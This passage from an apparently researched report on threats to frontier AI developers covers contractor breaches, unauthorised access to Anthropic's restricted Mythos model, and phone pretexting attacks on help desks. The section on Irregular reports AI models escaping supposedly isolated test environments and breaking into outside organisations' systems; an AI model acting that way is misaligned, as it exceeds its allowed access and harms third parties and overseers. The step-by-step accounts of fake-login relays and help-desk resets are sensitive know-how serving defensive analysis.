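The later evidence conflicts. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Meta said that it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review. But Mercor wrote in June that every frontier lab had recently given it more work. Meta is the better source on whether it still uses Mercor, though both statements can be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or counted only labs that were still customers.

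Losing Meta does not seem to have hurt Mercor's prospects much. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was discussing an investment at twice its valuation of the previous October, and that its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab probably can't rely on fear of losing business to make a supplier spend more on security, and will have to demand that spending.

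#### How many others

The number of organisations affected is still uncertain. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM, but it had no way to count them, and the phrase made its own breach sound less unusual. The Next Web reports that the earlier Trivy attack affected more than 1,000 business software environments, including systems of the European Commission. The EU's incident-response team attributed the Commission's breach to the same campaign.

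PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads is more reliable, but it doesn't measure how many companies were affected. Automated build systems install the same package repeatedly, so one company may account for hundreds of downloads. After a download, the attackers still have to pick out the useful credentials and try them before the owner replaces them, so a download doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in.

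More victims may come forward. Nolan compares the campaign to the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, in which a criminal group breached hundreds of organisations through one flaw and kept making extortion attempts for months.

LiteLLM's makers were two steps removed from Mercor's customers, and Aqua was three. This distance matters to an AI developer because any security terms in its contract with Mercor would not bind the makers of free software that Mercor installs, or the makers of the tools they use. TeamPCP used its attack on Trivy to prepare the one on LiteLLM, and the second attack compromised Mercor, which worked for several frontier labs.

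### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Two weeks after the malicious LiteLLM release, outsiders began using one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

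A small group was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members collected information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. They kept using the model regularly, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

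Knowing a restricted model's address is normally not enough to use it, because the server also checks who is sending the request. The group probably used a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and The Next Web says that a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. If so, the group had an account that Anthropic's systems accepted and only needed to find the model's address.

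Some reports also say that the group used details from the Mercor breach to work out the address. That is plausible, since people who rate a company's models may see the names and addresses it gives them. But The Next Web's account does not mention Mercor, and someone who already worked for a contractor could have known the naming pattern without any stolen files.

#### Use of the model and possession of its weights

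The group could use Mythos Preview, but nothing in the reports suggests that it had the weights. Its members sent requests to a server and received answers. Anthropic could therefore still block their requests and close the account, whereas it could not have stopped them from running a stolen copy. Access through a server also gives users no obvious way to copy the weights. They can train a second model on the first model's answers, but the result is an imitation, and a good one requires a great many answers.

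Unauthorised users can do harm without stealing a model's weights. Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers during testing, and someone with access could have used it to break into systems. The group reportedly said it was only curious, but Anthropic could check that only against its logs of what the group had done.

The group had been using the model for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its report, and Anthropic said in its statement that it was investigating that report. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Anthropic had not found the intrusion on its own. Sending requests to a model is normal use of a contractor's account, so automated alerts may have had little to detect.

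Anthropic said in its first statement, in April, that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. The investigation was still under way at the time, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a final conclusion since, so that statement remains the main public evidence on how far the group got.

### Irregular, summer 2026

A contractor can also leave a security gap by mistake. Irregular, an Israeli firm, tests how well AI models can hack by giving them targets and tools inside an environment that is supposed to have no connection to real systems.

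eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that models from all three developers got out of such environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Meta's case is the simplest. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), a "misconfiguration" by Irregular had left internet access open, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model used a security flaw to break into another organisation.

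The cause seems to have been a misunderstanding about who had secured the environment. A developer that hires a specialist to run a test can easily assume the specialist has cut the internet connection, while the specialist may assume the agreed set-up is already offline. Either could have found the error before the test by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the environment.

None of these accounts reports a loss of weights. The same misunderstanding would be more dangerous if the evaluator ran the model on its own machines, because the open connection would then lead out of a network that held a copy of the weights.

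### Bribed contractors

In all the cases described so far, the contractor's employer was either a victim or careless. A contractor's workers can also sell their access. The best-documented recent example is from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange.

Coinbase announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support workers to copy customers' records. The records included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, and parts of social security and bank account numbers, but not passwords or the keys that control customers' money. The criminals wanted the records to phone customers, pose as Coinbase and persuade them to send their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest.

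Coinbase reported in a filing with the state of Maine that 69,461 people were affected. It told investors to expect costs of $180 million to $400 million, mostly for repairing the damage and repaying customers who had been deceived, which is surely many times what the bribes cost.

Coinbase said its monitoring had caught workers looking at records without a business reason in the months before the ransom demand, and that it had dismissed them. But it realised the incidents were part of a single campaign only when the criminals wrote to it. Reuters later reported that part of the leak came to light when an employee of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, was caught in India photographing a work screen with a personal phone. A cap on outgoing data does not prevent someone from photographing a screen.

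An AI developer's support contractors could leak customers' details in the same way, and its data workers could photograph labelling instructions or an unreleased model's answers. This method would work poorly against weights, which are far too large to photograph and which support workers have no reason to access. An attacker using bribes to get the weights would have to pay one of the much smaller number of people who administer the machines that hold them, or a contractor whose login could serve as a foothold.

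The Coinbase case supports the RAND experts' view that criminal groups have high odds of succeeding with bribes, at least when they target low-paid workers with access to records. It is much weaker evidence about well-paid engineers, who have more to lose and whose colleagues know them.

### Remote workers with false identities

An attacker can also get hired as a contractor. The US Justice Department has prosecuted a series of cases in which North Korean computer specialists got remote jobs at American companies by posing as Americans.

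The scheme usually needs a helper in the United States. The worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity and passes a video interview. The company then mails a laptop to the helper's address, believing it is the new employee's home. The helper keeps the laptop switched on and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the connection seems to come from an American house. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a laptop farm.

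Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that, according to the Justice Department, placed workers at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. A month earlier, the department had announced charges over another scheme, which used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies.

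One victim of that second scheme was a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. Prosecutors said that someone abroad had used the contractor's laptop to reach technical data under US export controls. The contractor was not a frontier developer and the data were not model weights, but the case shows that a worker hired this way can reach files that a government wants to keep from foreign states.

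Most of these workers seem to have wanted their salaries, which help fund the North Korean government. Their cases are therefore good evidence that a false applicant can get hired, but poorer evidence of what one would do inside an AI lab. An impostor who wanted the weights would need a job with access to them, and RAND's experts gave only the most capable states a high chance of succeeding with planted candidates.

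An impostor may find it easier to get hired by a data supplier than by a lab. The supplier hires many people quickly, works with them entirely online and may never meet them in person. The lab has to trust the supplier's identity checks. If Lapsus$ really has 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents from Mercor, it has much of what an impostor would need to apply for similar work under the name of a real doctor or engineer.

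No frontier AI developer appears to have confirmed publicly that someone bribed one of its contractors, or that it hired a worker under a false identity. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had obtained and kept jobs at other large American technology companies by using Claude to help with their applications and then with the work itself. The lack of confirmed cases at the AI developers is only mildly reassuring, since an employer has little reason to investigate the identity of someone who does the job competently.

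## How phone pretexting gets past a login

An outsider can get an employee's access by phoning the company's help desk, or one of its staff, and taking over an existing account. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that voice phishing was the way in for 11 percent of the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Only software flaws, at 32 percent, were more common. Email phishing had fallen to 6 percent. These percentages leave out cases where Mandiant could not identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They also cover only successful break-ins that Mandiant investigated, so they don't show how often such calls fail.

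Most of the calls in public incident reports follow one of three patterns.

| Pattern | What the caller asks for | Which check fails | What the attacker then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk reset: the caller poses as an employee who can't log in | A new password, a new device for the second proof, or both | The help desk's check of the caller's identity | A working login in the employee's name |
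| Malicious application: the caller poses as IT support | The employee's approval for an application to connect to company data | The employee's judgement of what the application is | An access token with the rights the employee approved |
| Relayed login: the caller poses as IT support and stays on the line | The employee's password and code, typed into a fake login page | The employee's check of the web address, and a second proof that an attacker can pass on | A logged-in session, and often a registered device of the attacker's own |

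### Resetting a login through the help desk

Account recovery, the process that lets people back in when they forget a password or lose a phone, is often weaker than the login it replaces. Callers can't present the password or second proof they have lost, so the help desk has to identify them in some other way, often by asking for facts that stolen HR records contain. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) tells help desks to reject requests that rest only on an employee ID, a social security number or a manager's name, because ShinyHunters, an extortion group, already has such data from earlier breaches.

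A help desk agent can also make exceptions. Login software rejects any wrong code, but an agent may help a colleague who is about to miss a deadline. The desk's job is to get people working again, and its managers probably hear more complaints about locked-out staff than about impostors being let in.

An attacker can target either the login or the help desk's account recovery process, whichever is easier. A developer may give every engineer a hardware key, but the key offers little protection against phone pretexting if a help desk agent will remove it from the account and register another device for anyone who knows the engineer's start date.

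#### Co-op and Marks and Spencer

The British retailer Co-op has given the clearest confirmed account of a help-desk reset. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a member of parliament asked Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, whether someone had phoned and posed as a colleague to change a password. "Absolutely," Elsey replied. The attackers got the colleague's account reset by answering a number of security questions correctly. On this evidence, nobody skipped a step in the reset procedure.

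The attackers began to misuse the account about an hour later, on 25 April 2025. Co-op's monitoring restricted it within minutes, and staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking the attackers out of accounts. The attackers still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. The following Thursday, Co-op found software inside its network trying to contact the attackers' website, which is how ransomware often arrives. Co-op blocked the traffic, rebuilt about 40 key systems and restored service after about two weeks.

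Attackers broke into Marks and Spencer (M&S), another British retailer, eight days before the Co-op attack. M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" and that M&S discovered them on 19 April. They posed as a particular person and had that person's details. Norman said a third party was involved in the break-in, but did not say that the attackers used the phone or that a help desk reset a password.

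Much of the press coverage has assumed both. Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract* reports that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT company, ran the M&S help desk and had authority to process password resets. TCS says the attack compromised none of its systems or users, according to Retail Systems' *TCS denies breach in wake of M&S cyber attack*. That could be true even if an agent had helped an impostor, because the stolen account would have belonged to M&S. Neither company appears to have confirmed that an agent did so. M&S later gave the help-desk work to another supplier, and both companies say this process had begun before the attack.

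M&S expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance, largely because it shut down systems to contain the attack and could not sell clothes online for weeks. Norman said that about 50,000 people work on the company's systems, and that an attacker has to be lucky with only one of them. M&S also found it hard to separate its systems because old and new ones were so interconnected. Co-op had separated its systems more thoroughly, and its online shops and payments kept running. This difference matters more to an AI developer than the retail losses, because the same kind of separation protects model weights.

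#### Clorox and Cognizant

Staff at Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, phoned a service desk run by the IT company Cognizant when they needed a new password or had to reset a device linked to their account. Clorox says that attackers got into its network through this desk in August 2023 without having to answer any questions. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant in California over the breach. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Clorox puts the damage at $380 million and also accuses Cognizant of prolonging the recovery by botching its response.

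The complaint includes three partial transcripts of calls. In one, the caller says they have no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to provide one. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the transcripts allegedly show agents resetting passwords without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name. The Record reports that Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login without verifying their identity.

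Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed. Clorox chose which parts of the calls to put in its complaint, and its version remains an allegation. People at the time linked the attack to Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for impersonating staff, but no one has confirmed the link, according to SecurityWeek.

If Clorox is right, an agent who followed the rules could have stopped this caller. Following the rules would not have helped Co-op, where the attackers passed the identity check. Mandiant also now considers an employee number and a manager's name, which Cognizant's agents could have asked for, insufficient by themselves to verify a caller.

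Clorox and M&S had both outsourced their help desks. A company that does this lets a contractor issue logins for the company's employees, including those with far more access than any contractor would have. An AI developer that limits a support contractor to a few harmless systems gains little if the contractor's staff can reset a researcher's password.

Attackers have also phoned help desks posing as an outside software vendor. Mandiant has seen them try to persuade help desk staff to approve or install a malicious application. Other callers make the same request directly to ordinary employees.

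### Getting an employee to approve an application

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how a group of attackers phoned employees of multinational companies and posed as IT support. Google calls the group UNC6040, using "UNC" for groups it has not yet tied to a known organisation. The callers wanted access to the companies' customer records in Salesforce, and they often used an altered copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for importing and exporting records in bulk.

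The caller directed the employee to the genuine Salesforce page for connecting applications and had them enter a code. This linked the attackers' copy of Data Loader to the company's records, which the attackers could then search and export. In some cases they had named the application "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story about a support ticket.

The password and second proof worked as intended here, because the right person was logged in to the right website. Even a phishing-resistant key would not have blocked the approval. The company had given the employee the right to approve the request, but the employee misunderstood what they were approving.

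Like the Drift thieves, the attackers obtained tokens for Salesforce accounts, but they had to deceive someone at each target company. A Google spokesperson told Reuters in June 2025 that the campaign had affected about 20 organisations, only some of which had lost data.

The attackers' skill varied. One exported records in small batches but got only about 10 percent of the data before the victim noticed and revoked access. Another made small test queries first, then sped up and copied entire tables.

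The attackers often went beyond Salesforce. Their servers also hosted a fake login page for Okta, a service that many companies use for single sign-on, and the callers asked some employees directly for passwords and codes. UNC6040 used these logins to get into victims' Okta and Microsoft 365 accounts and copy data from them. A sales employee who thought they were fixing a support ticket could thus have given the attackers access to the company's email and documents.

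Some victims heard nothing for months, until someone claiming to belong to ShinyHunters contacted employees and demanded bitcoin within 72 hours. Google tracks these extortionists separately, as UNC6240, and thinks UNC6040 may have passed them the stolen data to make money from it.

By August 2025 UNC6040 had replaced Data Loader with its own scripts. It was also registering its applications with accounts stolen from unrelated organisations instead of Salesforce trial accounts. A company that had responded to Google's first warning by blocking altered copies of Data Loader would have missed the new scripts.

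#### The theft from Google

Google was one of the victims. It published its warning about UNC6040 on 4 June 2025, and on 5 August it added that similar activity had affected one of its corporate Salesforce instances in June. (An instance is one customer's separate set-up of the program, with its data.) The instance stored contact information and related notes for small and medium-sized businesses. Google says that the attacker retrieved data during a short period before the company cut off access, and that the data were basic and largely public, such as business names and contact details. By 8 August, Google had finished notifying the people affected.

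Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. This makes the theft the closest public case to a phone-based intrusion at a frontier developer. The resemblance is limited, because a list of business contacts does not help anyone reach Gemini's weights and Google's account mentions no other affected system. Google also doesn't describe the call, so it is unclear which employee the attacker deceived or what else that person could have approved. Google lost the data even though it was tracking the group responsible.

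### Relaying a login through a fake page

In January 2026 Mandiant reported a new wave of calls whose methods resembled those behind earlier ShinyHunters extortion, according to The Hacker News (2026). These callers wanted the single sign-on account itself. Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to BlackFile*, give the fullest description, based on a group that Google calls UNC6671:

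1. The caller, whom the group has hired for the job, often rings an employee's personal mobile phone. This avoids the company's security tools and its normal support channels.
2. The caller poses as IT support and says that the employee must update their multi-factor authentication or switch to passkeys, which are login keys stored on a phone or computer.
3. The employee opens a copy of the company's login page and types in their password. The attackers immediately enter it on the real page.
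4. The real page asks for the second proof. The employee thinks this is part of the set-up, and reads out the code or approves the prompt on their phone.
5. The attackers are now logged in, and they register a device of their own for future logins.

The second proof fails because a code works for whoever enters it first. It shows that the employee is present and cooperating, but not which website they are looking at. A hardware key or passkey works only at the web address where its owner registered it, so it would not give the copied site a usable response. Larsen and colleagues recommend both for this reason. The callers' story suits a company that is moving its staff to passkeys, because the company has probably told them to expect instructions from IT, and those who haven't switched yet still have the codes that the attackers need.

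The fifth step has the same weakness as account recovery. Many companies let anyone who is already logged in add a new device, on the assumption that the login proved who they were. Once the attackers have added their own device, they no longer need the employee, and a new password alone may not lock them out. Because of the attackers' story, an employee who sees an alert about the new device will assume it is part of the update.

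#### What one login opened

UNC6671 used the single sign-on accounts it had taken over to enter Microsoft's document stores, SharePoint and OneDrive, as well as Salesforce and the customer support program Zendesk. It searched some of them for words such as "confidential". Its script took more than a million files from one victim. At an AI developer, that many documents would be a rich source of algorithmic insights, though they should not include the weights.

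Bulk copying of this kind can be hard to see in the logs. In later intrusions, the group's scripts fetched documents the way a web browser does when someone opens a page. Microsoft's software often logged these files as "accessed" rather than "downloaded", and many security teams look mainly for downloads.

An intruder can also use the stolen mailbox to deceive people at other organizations. The Hacker News describes a January case in which the attackers sent phishing emails from compromised accounts to the victim's contacts at cryptocurrency companies, then deleted the messages. An AI developer could receive such an email from a supplier's real address.

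#### Who makes the calls

More than one group has used the ShinyHunters name. Mandiant attributed the January calls to two groups, UNC6661 and UNC6671, and told The Hacker News that it had seen no overlap between UNC6661 and UNC6040, the group behind the 2025 calls. Larsen and colleagues judge that UNC6671 works independently of ShinyHunters, although it borrowed the name at least once to make its threats more credible. Several groups have evidently learned the method, so one or two arrests are unlikely to end its use.

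UNC6671 first called itself BlackFile, then announced in May 2026 that it was shutting down "under this name". By August, Google had linked it to four new names: Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. Google thinks the same group is most likely behind all of them, but does not rule out former partners who share the same tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift*, reports that the attackers registered a new web domain about every 1.6 days in June and July.

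SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* reports that the attackers had also improved their calls by making the help desk's real number appear on the employee's phone, which defeats the simplest check an employee can make. Once inside a mailbox, they could exploit account recovery again, this time without deceiving a help-desk agent. They requested password resets for applications that were not connected to single sign-on, received the reset links in the mailbox, and deleted the confirmations and warnings that followed.

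The calls pay well. Google found that 18 of the group's bitcoin wallets received about $10.7 million between January and May 2026. RAND assumes that a crime syndicate spends up to $1 million on a single operation, so the group could have paid for ten operations of that size with this money. Its usual targets give in because they fear their data will be published, and the group adds to the pressure by leaving executives threatening voicemails. In severe cases it has resorted to swatting, or making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home.

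The two counts below are of organisations targeted, not confirmed breaches. In January 2026 the security firm Silent Push listed more than 100 organisations in *SLSH Malicious "Supergroup" Targeting 100+ Organizations via Live Phishing Panels*, after finding fake domains made for them. SecurityWeek notes that it was unclear whether the attackers had used the domains or got in. *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by August the Redact, Pink, Falcon and Helix campaign had targeted over 200 firms, including Blackstone, KKR and Moody's. Some of the companies paid ransoms, but their names are not public.

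An attacker who gets through the login may still be unable to open a company's applications. Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share warnings about attacks, describes one such case in *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026). The attacker called an employee, posing as a named member of the company's own security staff. The employee entered their password on a fake page and approved the prompt, and the attacker briefly reached the dashboard that lists the company's applications. But the company's systems also checked which device was connecting, and the attacker could not open any of the applications.

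### Calls to AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a phone call let an intruder reach its models, research or source code. Google's loss of business contacts is the only confirmed theft of this type at a frontier developer. None of the software and technology companies on Silent Push's January list, such as Atlassian, Canva and HubSpot, is a frontier developer.

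People have also tried to deceive these companies' staff by means other than phone calls. In 2024, OpenAI said that a group with apparent ties to China had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent its employees customer-support emails to phish them (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). A year earlier, someone had reportedly got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stolen details about the design of its technology. Reports of that breach, such as ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), do not establish that a phone call was involved.

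The forum breach is a reason not to read much into the lack of public cases. OpenAI told its staff and board about it in April 2023, but the public learned of it only the following year, from The New York Times. Some breaches become public because the victim has to notify the people affected, as Co-op did when criminals took its members' personal details, or because extortion gangs threaten to publish what they steal. A developer that lost only research notes might have no customers to notify, and a state that wanted the notes for its own models would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

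## How often people comply in controlled tests

Public incident reports mostly describe impostors' calls that worked, because companies rarely announce that an employee hung up on one. Testers who make such calls with an organisation's permission can also count the people who refuse, but few have published their results. The best-known tests with live callers are about twenty years old.

### Calls to tax agency staff

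The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tested IRS employees by phone in 2001, 2004 and 2007. Its callers posed as the IT help desk, said they were fixing a network problem, and asked each employee to change their password to one the caller suggested. In the two later tests, they also asked for the employee's username.

In tests by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), 71 of 100 IRS employees complied in August 2001 and 35 of 100 in December 2004, according to TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005). In 2007, TIGTA called 102 people, and 61 (60 percent) complied. Only eight of the 102 reported the call as suspicious, although IRS rules required it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007).

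With about 100 calls per test, chance could easily move a result by ten points, but probably not by the 25 points that separate 2004 from 2007. The 2004 figure may have been low because the IRS had held a computer security awareness week from 29 November to 3 December, so the reminders were fresh when the auditors phoned. If that was the cause, the effect had worn off by 2007.

The employees who complied in 2004 gave various reasons. Some didn't know the rules, and some wanted to help once they heard the words "IT helpdesk". Others were having network problems, so the call seemed legitimate. Some looked for the caller's invented name in the IRS address book, failed to find it, and changed their password anyway. A few hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. The last two groups checked before acting, as security trainers recommend, but one ignored the result and the other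 asked managers who knew no more than they did.

In 2004 the auditors chose whom to call by judgement, not at random, and left out the IT and security departments, so the percentages can't simply be applied to the whole agency. The Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS* (2007) did this when it multiplied the 2007 rate by 100,000 workers and concluded that almost 60,000 were susceptible. A password was also more useful to an attacker then than it is at a company that requires a second proof of identity. Even in 2004, TIGTA thought that the IRS's outer defences reduced the risk from outsiders, and worried more about a disgruntled employee using a colleague's password.

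The auditors tested how employees responded to calls from a fake help desk. They did not phone the real help desk and ask for a reset, which is how attackers got into Co-op, so their results provide little evidence of how often that method works.

### Recorded calls to a university

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger test that used recordings instead of live callers. In March 2017, an automated system phoned 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University, whose staff did not know about the test. A recording told the listener a story and asked them to press 1 to continue. A second recording asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which can help a thief impersonate them. To protect people, the system logged only whether someone pressed a key, not which one.

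Of the 3,000 people, 148 (4.9 percent) entered at least one digit. Some may have typed false numbers, so the researchers excluded those who said in a survey afterwards that they had not believed the call. This left 3.7 percent, whom the researchers describe as "possibly tricked".

Most of the calls reached voicemail, so these rates are much lower than they would be among people who answered. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue, 58 percent entered digits. Many sceptics had hung up before pressing 1, so the rate among everyone who heard the story is between the rate for all calls and 58 percent.

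The researchers divided the numbers into ten groups of 300 and varied the call. The seven versions below all used the same kind of synthetic male voice.

| Claimed caller | Story | What the phone displayed | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|---|
| University payroll office | Pay withheld | Local number and the name "W-2 Administration" | 10.3% |
| University payroll office | Pay withheld | Local number | 7.0% |
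| University payroll office | Bonus issued | Local number | 6.0% |
| IRS | Tax lawsuit | Toll-free number | 4.0% |
| IRS | Tax lawsuit | Local number | 2.0% |
| IRS | Tax lawsuit | Washington number | 0.7% |
| IRS | Unclaimed tax return | Washington number | 0.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the calls succeeded because of the faked caller ID, but the results point more strongly to the story. Displaying the name of a payroll office raised the rate from 7.0 to 10.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Posing as an office inside the university made a larger and statistically clear difference. Even when both calls showed a local number, the story about withheld pay possibly tricked more than three times as many people as the story about an IRS lawsuit.

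Most people who explained why they rejected the IRS calls said that the IRS doesn't phone people this way. They had presumably learned this from years of public warnings about that scam. Few people had received such warnings about the university's payroll office, and an attacker with stolen internal messages can invent a story that no one has been warned about.

Tu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Aburrous and colleagues, in which women phoned 50 of their co-workers to try to get their online banking logins and succeeded with 32 percent. Since the employees knew the callers, this result is closer to what a dishonest insider could achieve than to what a stranger could.

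### What CISA's red teams did after the first click

A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such tests and publishes accounts of some of them. The tests involve too few people to give a reliable compliance rate, but the accounts describe what happened after the first deception.

FCW's *CISA advisory details red team attack on critical infrastructure organization* (2023) reports that a red team sent tailored emails to seven employees in a 2022 test of a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure, and two of them clicked. This gave the team access to a workstation at each of two distant sites. CISA (2023) describes how the team then forged credentials, moved to machines at other sites and took full control of every workstation connected to the server that managed the organisation's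 devices. A request for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive business system, and the team ran out of time before it could try a promising plan for reaching another.

CISA (2024) reports that another team used phishing to get into a federal agency's Windows network, went undetected by the agency during the first phase, and then entered a partner organisation. In a test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the testers sent phishing emails to 13 employees. One responded and ran the testers' programs, but a technical control blocked the programs.

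A compliance rate therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker would break in. The IRS employees who changed their passwords would all count as failures in a test, but what an attacker could have done with each password depends on the systems it gave access to. At an AI developer, one deceived recruiter might expose very little or, as in the 2022 test, might give an attacker access to much of the office network.

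### How little phishing training changed

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee about one fake phishing email a month, drawn from ten different messages. Employees who clicked the link failed the test.

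The organisation had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

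The choice of message mattered far more. A fake notice about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently people had taken the mandatory annual security course and how often they clicked.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of sessions. Those who completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

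The study covers one employer, and clicking a link is a less serious mistake than giving away a password. But its main result agrees with an earlier randomised study by Lain and colleagues, which followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that on-the-spot training did not help.

#### What carries over to phone calls

The UC San Diego study tested only email, so its click rates don't directly measure how people respond to calls. A caller can answer an employee's doubts and press for a decision, but must also stay in role when the employee asks questions. The two emails about account problems, which are closest to an IT caller's usual story, had the lowest click rates, at under 2 percent each. The same kind of story persuaded 35 to 71 percent of the IRS employees by phone. Part of that gap may come from the medium and part from the twenty years between the tests,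 during which people saw many fake password notices.

Two findings are more likely to hold for calls. The first is that compliance depends heavily on the story the attacker tells, which Tu and colleagues also found in phone tests. A company that tests its staff with one weak story will underestimate how many would comply. The second is that someone who resists one attempt may fall for a later one. In the first month 9.7 percent of the hospital's employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56 percent had done so at least once. A company therefore can't protect itself by running one test and training only the employees who fail it.

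It is unclear whether training helps more against calls than against emails. The study trained people to spot suspicious emails, and a simple rule for calls, such as "hang up and ring the help desk yourself", may be easier to remember. But the IRS results give reason for doubt, because compliance rose between 2004 and 2007 even though the agency had agreed after the 2004 test to add social engineering to its compulsory training.

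### Shares of investigated break-ins

Security companies publish figures from far more cases, but these describe actual breaches and don't measure how often people comply. Kutscher's finding that 11 percent of intrusions in 2025 began with voice phishing draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced the company's annual breach report, says that breaches involving a third party rose by 60 percent and now make up 48 percent of the total, and that 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw. A breach can count towards both the 48 percent and the 31 percent, for example if the attackers exploited a flaw at a vendor.

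The share of break-ins that began with a call doesn't measure how often calls succeed. Suppose investigators handle 1,000 break-ins and find that 110 began with a call. The share is 11 percent whether callers tried 1,100 people or 110,000, but the success rate is 10 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second. The share can also rise because another route has become less common, even if callers succeed no more often.

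Estimates of how often attackers get in through phishing also vary by source. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports phishing in over a third of that quarter's cases where Talos could identify how the attackers got in, while Mandiant put email phishing at 6 percent for 2025. The two companies have different clients, covered different periods and may not define phishing in the same way.

Mandiant and Verizon both sell security services, so they benefit when readers take these threats seriously. Mandiant also sees only break-ins that someone has noticed. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days from the start of an intrusion to its discovery, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers with false identities. So the spies who would most want model weights are the most likely to be missing from a given year's figures.

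Verizon's announcement includes one figure about success, that "mobile social engineering success is up 40%". Ucar (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that people clicked 40 percent more often in simulated attacks by voice call and text message than in simulated email phishing. The figure doesn't show growth since last year, and Ucar says the report had never measured this at scale before. If 5 percent of people fell for the emails, about 7 percent fell for the phone versions. Ucar runs Keepnet, a company that supplied data for the report and sells products for managing this risk. The result is plausible, but it combines calls with texts and doesn't show how well calls work alone.

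### From one employee to a whole company

An attacker who wants a foothold needs only one person to comply. If each person complies with probability *p*, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people complies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that one person refuses. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* people refuse, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one person complies.

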